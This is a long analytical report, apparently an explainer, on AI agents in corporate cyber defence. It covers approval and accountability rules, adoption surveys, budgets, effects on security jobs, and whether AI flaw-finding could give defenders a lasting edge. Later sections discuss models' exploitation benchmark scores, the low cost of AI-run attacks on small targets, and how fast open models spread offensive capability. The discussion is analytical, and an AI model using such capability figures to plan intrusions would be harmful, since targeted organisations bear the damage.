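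The two requirements are compatible if people approve some types of action beforehand. A bank might let an agent disconnect any office laptop for up to an hour but require a person to approve each server disconnection. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar Australian advice to give agents more autonomy only as the organization gains confidence in them and in its ways of checking them.

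CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws about six weeks after it co-wrote the joint guidance. An agency can follow the guidance and meet the deadline if an AI agent prepares the fix and a person approves it the same day. The guidance also doesn't conflict with the British and Singaporean advice to automate patching, because automated patching doesn't require an AI agent.

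### Who answers for the damage

The joint guidance tells organizations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for AI agents in their policies. The Australian guide states that the "human cyber defender" should remain accountable for outcomes.

Holding the defender responsible for the agent's actions settles little if the defender is an analyst who approved 300 changes that day. The person who gave the agent its permissions had more influence over the result and more time to think. For its payment servers, a bank could make one executive responsible for setting the agent's limits and give that executive the authority to shut the agent off.

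When several agents share the work, the cause of an error can be hard to find. If one agent ranks a flaw too high, another plans a fix based on that ranking, and a third installs it, each may have done its own task as designed. According to the joint guidance, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

Customers will usually turn to the company they deal with, whoever caused the failure. Binance has pledged to cover all its customers' losses, though by November 3 only about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. The contract largely determines whether a company can recover such costs from the maker of a faulty agent. The Australian guide suggests asking vendors who is accountable for the AI's errors and how they investigate them. A company should get the answers in writing before turning on a product that can act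 alone, like Auto Remediation.

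## Are organizations handing security decisions to AI?

A company has to worry about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes only if it lets the agent act, and survey results vary widely on how far companies have gone. In December 2025, the consulting firm BCG reported that 7% of companies had deployed AI-enabled defense tools. In January 2026, a poll for Seemplicity, which sells software for managing the repair of security flaws, found that 88% of American enterprises were using AI for security.

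Adoption can't have risen from 7% to 88% in a month. BCG questioned senior leaders from many industries and countries, who may have counted only tools bought to counter AI attacks. Seemplicity questioned security leaders, who may have counted any product with an AI feature. Kai's claim that organizations are moving to autonomous defense can look premature or obvious, depending on the survey.

### Eight surveys, several questions

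The largest survey that asked about AI's permission to act is PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), which covers 71 countries. The security vendors Arctic Wolf (2026), Darktrace (*State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026) and Strike48 (*2026 State of Agentic Security*) also published their own results. Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026) reports on a poll by the consulting firm EY, and Palmer's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports on one by Flashpoint, which sells information about attackers.

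The table is ordered roughly from owning AI to letting it act. The dates for Seemplicity and PwC are when they surveyed people, and the other dates are when the results were published.

| Sponsor | Sample | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 500 senior leaders | December 2025 | Deploying AI-enabled defense tools | 7% have, 88% plan to |
| Seemplicity | 300 US security leaders | January 2026 | Using AI, and fully trusting its advice on priorities | 88% use it, 31% fully trust it |
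| Flashpoint | Security teams | October 2026 | Using AI agents for defense | 25% use them, 20% are piloting them, 35% are considering them, 20% have no plans |
| EY | 500 senior security leaders | April 2026 | Detecting the most persistent intruders largely with agents | 30% do, 62% expect to in two years |
| Strike48 | 100 security leaders | 2026 | Giving agents first-level analyst work | 84% say agents should do it, 22% are ready to automate it |
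| Arctic Wolf | 1,350 security and IT decision-makers | July 2026 | Trusting AI with narrow actions | 53% do |
| PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders | May to July 2026 | Authorizing agents to act in defense | 22% fully, 38% partly, 36% want people to lead |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | 2026 | Letting AI make even small fixes without human oversight | 86% don't allow it |

A company can have an AI tool without letting it do much. Arctic Wolf found that 94% of organizations use large language models, but only 14% have made AI central to their security operations. Surveys about AI agents can also produce very different figures. Darktrace found that 67% of companies had agentic AI in their security tools, while only 25% of Flashpoint's respondents were actively using it. Darktrace asked what the products contain and Flashpoint asked what the team does with them, so a company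 that has never switched on its agent could still count toward Darktrace's figure.

Trust depends on the task: 53% of Arctic Wolf's respondents trust AI to act, while 31% of Seemplicity's fully trust its advice. Advice is normally safer than action, but "fully" is a high bar, and Arctic Wolf's example was blocking a malicious internet address at a firewall, which staff can quickly undo.

PwC's results show the same thing within one survey. Only 22% of leaders would let agents carry out defensive actions without any approval, yet 46% were comfortable authorizing agents to remove malware and repair systems, and 47% to quarantine or delete phishing emails. Many people who reject autonomous defense in general evidently accept it for specific tasks, so a single percentage for "autonomous defense" leaves out most of what a CISO would want to know.

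The most relevant figures are about whether AI is allowed to make changes. Darktrace's result implies that at most 14% of organizations let AI make small fixes without oversight. Kai's figure for automated remediation is 32%, but the two may be compatible, because a company where an analyst watches the agent and can step in has oversight even if no one approves each action. Kai's figure may also include ordinary scripts. PwC's 22% measures what leaders would authorize, not what they have authorized.

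Arctic Wolf, Darktrace and Strike48 all sell AI defense and present the lack of trust in AI as a problem to solve. Darktrace warns that relying too heavily on human approval can recreate the backlog that AI was meant to clear. Still, a vendor gains little by exaggerating how many customers refuse to use its product's main feature, and PwC, which sells advice, found similar reluctance. Together, the surveys are good evidence that most organizations use AI in security and that most still keep people in charge of what it does.

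### The direction of change

These surveys can't be compared to show a trend over time, because the differences between their questions are far larger than any plausible change in a year. ISACA, a professional body, compared its own results and found that the share of organizations automating detection and response with AI rose from 29% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*. This is decent evidence of growth, but ISACA combined detection with response, so the 37% could include companies whose AI only raises alarms.

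Other evidence of a shift is mostly forecasts. Besides the rise in detecting persistent intruders, EY's respondents expected the share of companies running identity and access management largely with agents to grow from 23% to 51% in two years. This area is sensitive because it controls who can log in to what. Kai's CISOs expected a much smaller change, though Kai asked about a shorter period and used the broader term "machine-led".

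Repeating Kai's survey would help. If Wakefield polled another 500 CISOs and the share of machine-led companies rose from 35% to the expected 45%, the margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) = 0.06

A three-point rise could easily be chance, but a ten-point rise would be well above that six-point margin, provided Wakefield recruited the CISOs in the same way.

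### Why companies automate

Spending plans give the most direct support for Kai's explanation. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that the threat of AI hacking is raising budgets and that large companies plan to spend significantly more on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. PwC also found that 46% of leaders named defending against AI-enabled attacks as one of the main influences on their spending. But companies can use a model to find flaws without letting it fix them, and buying one will usually lengthen the queue of repairs.

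Two other surveys suggest a weaker effect. BCG found that only 5% of companies had significantly raised their security budgets because of AI, though it polled them before the strongest hacking models of 2026 appeared. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a larger and more recent survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Among executives whose budgets had grown, 48% gave increased business or operational risk as the reason, and only 3% named a major breach in their industry. "Operational risk" could include AI attacks, so this doesn't rule out Kai's explanation, but CISOs don't seem to be reacting mainly to breaches at other companies.

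The backlog is a simpler reason to automate, and it would apply even if attackers hadn't become any faster since 2018. More than half of the organizations in Seemplicity's survey said they frequently get more new findings in a month than they can resolve.

Staff shortages are another reason, and they existed well before AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* reports that 89% of CISOs in an earlier IANS survey said they were short of staff, mostly because of limits on hiring and budgets. PwC (2025) found that companies were prioritizing AI to address talent shortages. The same shortages also slow adoption, since half of PwC's respondents said they lacked the knowledge to apply AI to defense and 41% said they lacked relevant skills.

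Security budgets are also shifting toward software. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55% of companies in the 2026 IANS survey kept their security budgets flat or cut them. Software's share of the average budget rose from 29% to 35%, while staff's share fell from 39% to 37%.

Suppose a company with an average budget spent $10 million on security in 2025 and 5% more in 2026, the average growth that IANS found:

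| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Staff | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
| Software | $2.9 million | $3.7 million |

Spending on software grows by about a quarter, while spending on staff hardly changes and, after pay rises, buys slightly less work. The two editions of the survey polled different groups of executives, so the real changes may be smaller. But the pattern is consistent with CISOs being able to get approval for a new tool but not for another analyst. Dedicated AI security tools account for only 3% of the average budget, so most of that software isn't AI.

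Some companies acquire AI without choosing it. IANS researchers quoted in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) say vendors are "racing to monetize the AI hype by adding AI features". A company that renews its scanner contract may get an agent with the new version and then appear in surveys as a user of agentic AI. Customers also encourage vendors to add AI. In Arctic Wolf's survey, 51% said they required AI functions when choosing a vendor.

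Vendor promotion is the hardest influence to measure, because it works partly by persuading CISOs of the other reasons. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Exabeam in which respondents named AI as both the main reason their budgets were growing and the first thing they would cut if money became tight. A CISO who believed that only AI could keep up with attackers would presumably cut something else first, so some of this spending looks more like an experiment, or a response to an enthusiastic board, than an emergency measure.

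Experience with AI may also matter. Geller (2026), in *Businesses expand AI's cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows*, reports that the consulting firm KPMG found that 8% of organizations still experimenting with AI use it for cyber defense, a smaller share than among established users. Attackers also target companies that are new to AI, so one would expect a smaller difference if fear of attacks were the main driver.

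These explanations can all be true at once, and none of the surveys shows how much each contributes. Arctic Wolf may have the data for a partial test, since 63% of the organizations in its sample had suffered a significant security incident in the past year. If attacks make companies more willing to let AI act on its own, those organizations should be more willing to do so than the rest.

### Six in ten blamed the organization

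Cisco, which sells networking and security products, surveyed 8,000 security practitioners for *Relentless Defense* (2026). Asked what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident, six in ten pointed to something in their organization, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or gaps in skills, rather than a technical limitation. This challenges the idea that slow tools are the main problem.

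This question is better than most of the others because it asks about a particular event and doesn't mention AI. A practitioner who spent the first hour of an attack finding out who was allowed to shut down a server will probably remember doing so.

Seemplicity also found that security and engineering teams still negotiate who is responsible for each fix at 59% of organizations, and that half of security professionals spend more time on coordination than on technical analysis. An agent can't settle those negotiations. If it works across several teams' systems, it also needs permission from every team, which takes more coordination before the agent can help reduce it.

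The answer isn't entirely bad for Kai, because organizational problems slow down security work, which Kai wants to speed up. Cisco found that 60% of organizations take a day or longer to update their security controls, while only 14% can do it in real time. Once a company has agreed on which actions an agent may take, the agent can take them without finding the right person at three in the morning. But the company has to agree first, and doing so may make its people faster too.

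Cisco also scores organizations on defense and calls the top 8% "Relentless Defenders". Of these, 65% have deployed AI agents extensively, compared with 30% of the rest. Overall, about a third of organizations have done this. The top group is also more likely to have governance over its agents (86% against 37%), and 71% of the group saw incidents fall, compared with 41% of organizations overall.

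These comparisons are less useful than the answer about incidents because half of the score measures "friction", which includes whether teams work together. The finding that high scorers cooperate better is therefore partly built into the score. The drop in incidents isn't built in, but better-organized companies might have had fewer incidents without any agents. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since it sells connected security products and companies with disconnected teams and scattered data are likely buyers.

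### What happens to security staff

Most CISOs don't expect AI to replace their teams. In the 2026 IANS survey, 69% said it wouldn't reduce their existing headcount, and 81% expected it to create demand for new roles and skills. These are forecasts by managers who may not want to alarm their staff. A team can also shrink without layoffs if nobody replaces the people who leave.

Job advertisements are a more independent source, though they show what employers ask for, not whom they hire. The *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the staffing company CyberSN, counts 235,786 American security job postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

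The earlier years make it doubtful that AI caused the 2026 drop in postings. Postings rose by 31% in 2025, when companies were already adopting AI, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, attributes the swings in hiring of security leaders more to turnover among senior executives than to falling demand (Zorz, 2026, *The cyber talent shortage?*).

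The mix of jobs has changed more steadily. Defense roles, which include the analysts and engineers who run and monitor security controls, fell from 47.1% of postings in 2023 (about 129,000) to 41.5% in 2026 (about 98,000). Governance, risk and compliance roles rose from 9.4% (about 26,000) to 14.8% (about 35,000). Zorz reports that much of the growth in governance comes from privacy and cybersecurity lawyers, who don't supervise AI agents, so the shift is only weak evidence that software is doing more of the technical work and people more of the checking.

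Postings for penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, fell by nearly half in a year. AI models have become very good at that work, so this is the decline AI could most plausibly explain, but CyberSN's count of postings can't show the cause. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400.

*Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports an AI Workforce Consortium analysis of the G7 countries, which found that security postings rose 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. The share that required AI skills doubled to 28.5%. By contrast, CyberSN found that only 14.6% of American postings mentioned AI at all, slightly less than a year earlier. The two analyses cover different places and months and use different job sites, so both findings could be correct. Cisco founded the consortium with Google, Microsoft and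 other companies that sell AI, which is a reason for some caution about its finding that demand for AI skills is growing.

According to the consortium, analysts are moving from processing alerts to supervising the software that processes them. At the bank with 40,000 machines, an analyst who used to open a hundred alerts a day might now read the ten that an agent couldn't resolve, check a sample of those it dismissed and decide whether its reasons are sound. This work is more interesting but harder, because the agent handles the easy cases. In PwC's survey, 44% of CISOs named a lack of skills in overseeing AI as one of the top barriers to giving agents more autonomy.

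This could create a problem for beginners. The consortium reports that senior postings grew 65% between October 2025 and March 2026, while junior postings grew 5.9%. In CyberSN's data, only 7.3% of defense postings are for entry-level staff. Analysts have traditionally learned to recognize real attacks by reviewing thousands of false alarms. If agents take over that work, companies will need another way to train people to catch the agents' mistakes. The consortium suggests lab exercises in which students check agents' output, which seems sensible.

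Large companies are also creating posts to manage the change. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 65% of companies with annual revenue of at least $10 billion have a head of AI security, though only 18% have made it a separate job. Among companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, 9% have such a role. In every size group, at least 14% of companies said no single executive is accountable for how they govern AI.

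### Records that would show a shift

Surveys ask people what their software may do, but the software also keeps records of what it did. A company could calculate

Unattended share = changes made without prior approval / all security changes

The total would be misleading unless the company separated different kinds of change. Suppose the bank's software updates web browsers on 9,000 laptops overnight without approval, and engineers approve each of 100 changes to its servers. The unattended share is 99%, even though the bank hasn't let the software make any decisions about its most important systems. It would help to count the browser update as one decision instead of 9,000, and to report separate figures for laptops, servers and payment systems.

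The records should also show whether an AI agent chose the action or a script carried out a fixed instruction. Otherwise, a shift to AI would look the same as the automation companies have used for decades. When a person approved an action, the time between request and approval would suggest whether they had read the request.

Vendors are in the best position to publish such figures because they can combine many customers' records without naming anyone. Kai could report how many customers have turned on Auto Remediation, what share of repairs it completes without a person, and how often customers reverse a repair or turn the feature off. Surveys rarely capture companies that tried autonomy and then backed away from it.

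The figures would have to track the same customers over time to show that companies are delegating more decisions. For example, a vendor might have ten customers that let an agent make 10% of changes alone, then sign ten more that allow 50%. If all twenty make the same number of changes, the average rises from 10% to 30%, even though no company has changed how much it delegates.

Records of when companies widened their agents' permissions could also help test Kai's explanation. If companies did so in the weeks after a fast attack on themselves or a competitor, attacks are probably part of the reason. If they did so mostly when a contract came up for renewal or a hiring request was refused, budgets and bundling are more likely causes.

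## Could automation give defenders a lasting advantage?

Galina Antova, Kai's chief executive, predicted in an interview Alspach published on November 16, 2026, that advances in the most capable AI models could give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months, or between November 2027 and May 2028. Her forecast depends on organizations investing in faster defense, and she expects a couple of "bumpy" years first.

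A defensive advantage could mean that attacks are harder or that they do less damage, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes both. If finding a zero-day in a web browser became ten times as expensive, thieves who switched to stolen passwords might still do as much damage as before. A CISO would care about the forecast mainly if it meant fewer or less harmful breaches. To achieve that, defenders would have to remove flaws faster than programmers add them and install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. The advantage would be permanent only if it lasted after attackers got equally good models.

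### Why defenders might win

A software maker can search its own code for flaws before anyone else has a copy. It has the source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. A bank also knows how its 40,000 machines connect, which an intruder has to work out while trying not to set off an alarm. When a maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on any machine that installs the fix.

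Mozilla made this case in *The zero-days are numbered*, after Claude Mythos found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The company says that attackers used to benefit from the gap between what automated tools could find and what experts could. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw, but no defender could search millions of lines of code that thoroughly. Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't. It has also seen none that a top human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts that future models will discover entirely new types, and it concludes that the defects are finite.

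In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Fast patching is realistic for a browser that updates itself, but less so for a bank's old billing program.

### Can a program run out of flaws?

More than twenty years ago, researchers were arguing about whether a program's flaws are finite in practice. Fixing 40 flaws leaves attackers with little to find if the program has 50, but changes almost nothing if it has 50,000.

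In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that programs were running out. If they were, the rate at which people found flaws should have fallen over time:

Rate of discovery = N × b × e^(−bt)

Here N is the number of flaws at release, t is the time since release, and b reflects how quickly people find them. Rescorla compared this curve with records for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. People might keep finding flaws at the same rate for years, which would mean that patching was barely improving the software.

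Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reached a different conclusion with better data. Rescorla's database often left out older versions that contained a flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead checked the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to find when each flaw entered the code. In the first half of their 7.5-year study, people reported 58 flaws that had been there from the start, and in the second half they reported 28.

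Ozment and Schechter counted 87 of the original flaws, and their model estimated that these made up 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. Discovery was slow, since half of the reported flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking, and nobody had recorded how much effort went into the search.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. Both programs became less vulnerable with age. Yet in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mythos soon found 271 more. One of the flaws was 20 years old, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. An estimate like 67.6% therefore covers only the flaws people could find at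 the time, and a better model can uncover many more.

In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, the newsletter writer mtslive sees signs in the same results that flaws are running out. Models found hundreds of flaws in Firefox but only one old flaw in some of the world's most heavily tested software, as one would expect if each flaw is harder to find than the last. The evidence so far fits both views, but results from the next generation of models could distinguish them. If mtslive is right, those models should find little in code that AI has already searched.

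### When both sides search harder

AI helps attackers find flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts. In their model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only those the defender missed:

Expected zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D) / N

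The middle column below shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. The last column shows the result if defenders instead fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker, all fixed in time | Usable by the attacker, half fixed in time |
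|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When an attacker and a defender each find few of the flaws in software, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, more searching hurts the attacker because the defender has removed so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated flaw-finding could follow this pattern, though they call its short-term effect ambiguous. They expect it to favor defenders in the long run if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

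The last column never turns in the defender's favor. If defenders fix in time a share r of the flaws they find, the attacker's total peaks when each side finds N/(2r) flaws. If r is one half or less, the two sides can't get past that peak, because they would have to find more flaws than the program contains. Better search tools then keep helping the attacker if both sides search with equal effort. Recent repair rates are much lower than half. Organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, and open-source maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Neither figure is exactly r, since attackers ignore most flaws, but both suggest that Antova is right to make the forecast depend on faster repair.

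Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar models, they will find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender and could offset the attacker's early gains. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, gives an example of this overlap. Its author used three other models to find a flaw that Mythos had already found in an operating system's core. One of the three was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The search is easier when you know there is something to find, so this doesn't show that weaker models can match Mythos. If they can, though, a defender who uses them to find and fix flaws will have removed much of what an attacker with the same models would find.

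Finally, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose programmers add 10 a month and defenders remove a fixed share of those present each month. The number of flaws will settle where additions equal removals:

Flaws present = new flaws per month / share removed per month

With 10 new flaws a month, removing 5% of all flaws each month eventually leaves 200, while removing 50% leaves 20. If AI-written code doubles the new flaws to 20 a month, removing 50% leaves 40. Mozilla likewise warns that AI may produce code too complex for people to understand, with flaws that multiply as fast as AI can find them.

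Data from the testing company Veracode seem to contradict the OpenBSD results, but they cover whole applications, while Ozment and Schechter followed flaws in the original code. According to SoS-VO's *Apps Gain More Security Flaws as They Get Older*, 32% of applications had a flaw at the first scan, and nearly 70% had at least one after five years in use. Companies keep adding features and outside components to their applications, so an application can become less secure overall even as its old code gets safer.

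### The attacker's other options

A patch tells attackers where the flaw was. Rescorla argued that finding and publishing a flaw reduces the cost of break-ins only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

Here p is the chance that a criminal would have found the flaw anyway. The private cost comes from attacks before the flaw is public, and the public cost comes from later attacks on unpatched machines. If the private cost is $2 million and the public cost is $8 million, publishing pays only if p is above 80%. Rescorla thought rediscovery was rare, but Ozment (2005) soon presented data against that view. AI makes rediscovery much more likely, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws, as does faster patching. If faster patching cut the public cost to $1 million, publishing would pay whenever p was above 33%.

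Some equipment will stay unpatched. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects attackers to concentrate on old systems if defenders can find flaws there but can't reliably fix them. He suggests that AI could instead screen traffic to those systems and block attacks. But the devices that screen traffic can have flaws too. In *Vulnerability flood is here*, Sophos, itself a firewall vendor, describes a five-year campaign in which Chinese state-backed groups broke in through firewalls and remote-access equipment.

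Even a company with no software flaws would have other weak points. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* describes stolen credentials, phishing and poorly divided networks as a bigger problem for most organizations than zero-days. Mozilla's argument doesn't apply to phishing, because teaching one employee to recognize a fake login page doesn't protect the others. Passwordless login would help more, and companies can adopt it without AI agents.

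An attacker needs only one path into a company, but each path usually has several steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this an "OR-of-ANDs": any path will do, but every step on it has to work. With n independent paths of k steps each, and a chance s of success at each step,

Chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − sᵏ)ⁿ

If an attacker can try 20 paths, each with three steps and a 50% chance of success at each step, the attacker succeeds on at least one path 93% of the time. If defenders cut the chance at each step to 20%, that falls to 15%. Real paths share steps, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that defenders can gain a lot without closing every path. An autonomous system that cuts off an infected machine within a minute makes the later steps harder, even if the intruder got in with a stolen password. Making those steps harder may be a better way to gain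 the advantage Antova predicts than finding every flaw.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations before anyone else, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. How long such a head start lasts depends largely on open-weight models, which developers can't take back after release. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

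Repair takes almost as long. If maintainers take the conventional 90 days to fix a flaw and the median organization takes the 43 days Verizon reports to install the patch, the total is 133 days, more than four months. Finding the flaw takes additional time, and half of organizations are slower to patch. Some attackers also won't wait for an open model, since they already get help from closed ones.

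Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit what its open models give attackers. It removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but kept general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
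| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor had three months earlier, probably because exploiting flaws relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. Attackers can instead use DeepSeek's model, which scores higher, so one company's restraint has limited effect.

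Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind in July, when British and American government institutes tested it on 41 exploitation tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, also found that closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tests, though the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

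Governments and other companies are also trying to slow the spread. Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model because of its hacking ability. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. But limits on flaw-finding tools hurt defenders too. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

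Defenders benefit most from a head start if software can run out of flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a better model stops being an advantage when a field nears its performance ceiling, because weaker models do almost as well. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. In software, the ceiling would be a model that finds every flaw. Defenders who had such a model first and fixed the flaws it found would have little to fear from an attacker who got one later.

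### Who would get the advantage

Large companies could gain the advantage while smaller organizations fall further behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations with weak security, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favorable result for defenders assumes that defenders invest. In their model, if a defender invests nothing (D = 0), the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

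Mozilla needed code from more than 100 people to fix the Firefox flaws, while many open-source projects have only a small team, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Companies of every size depend on software from such projects.

Cheap attacks could also make small organizations worth attacking. Suppose a school district would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 5% chance of getting it. The attack would bring in $1,000 on average, so it isn't worth spending $5,000 of an expert's time on the break-in, but it is worth spending $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the British test. Real attacks have other costs, such as collecting the money, but a district could no longer rely on being too small to attack.

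Schools get some benefits without investing in AI. When a browser or laptop maker finds and fixes flaws in its products, a district with automatic updates receives the same fixes as a bank. The district still has to fix its own weak passwords, forgotten servers and badly configured accounts. A small district may gain more by moving to services that someone else maintains than by buying an autonomous system that its two technicians can't supervise.

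Antova calls critical infrastructure an "Achilles heel" because hostile states could exploit its weaknesses. The forecast is least plausible there, because a refinery that can patch only during a planned shutdown may not have one before May 2028. Its best chance of an early advantage is to keep attackers from reaching its controllers.

### What to measure by the end of 2027

Most of the useful measurements already exist. The thresholds in the table are rough judgments, except those for zero-days, which mark changes from 2025 that would be hard to attribute to chance.

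| Measure | Latest figure | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws a new model finds in Firefox | 271 (April 2026) | A few dozen, mostly in new code | Hundreds more in old code |
| Zero-days that attackers used in a year, by Google's count | 90 (2025) | 65 or fewer | 120 or more |
| Reported open-source flaws patched, by Anthropic's count | 12% (November 2026) | More than half | Little change |
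| Flaws in CISA's catalog fully fixed, by Verizon's count | 26% (2025) | More than half | Little change |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months | Clearly longer than repair takes | Shorter than repair takes |

The Firefox test is the most direct check on whether flaws are running out, but the new model would have to search about as thoroughly as Mythos did. Otherwise, a low count might only mean that Mozilla spent less on the search. Zero-day counts are harder to interpret because AI may help defenders notice attacks they used to miss, which would raise the count even if attacks didn't increase.

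None of these figures measures harm. To measure it, investigators would need to count breaches and losses separately for large companies, small organizations and critical infrastructure. Verizon's finding that 31% of break-ins came through software flaws isn't enough, because that share would also fall if password theft grew. Some of the evidence will arrive late. If Verizon keeps to its schedule, it won't publish its data for the year to October 2027 until 2028.

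No result from 2027 could show that defenders have a permanent advantage, because the advantage would have to last after attackers get better models. When an open-weight model matches Mythos, investigators can check whether break-ins through software flaws jump in the following months. If break-ins don't jump, even at companies that patch slowly, Antova's forecast will look much stronger.
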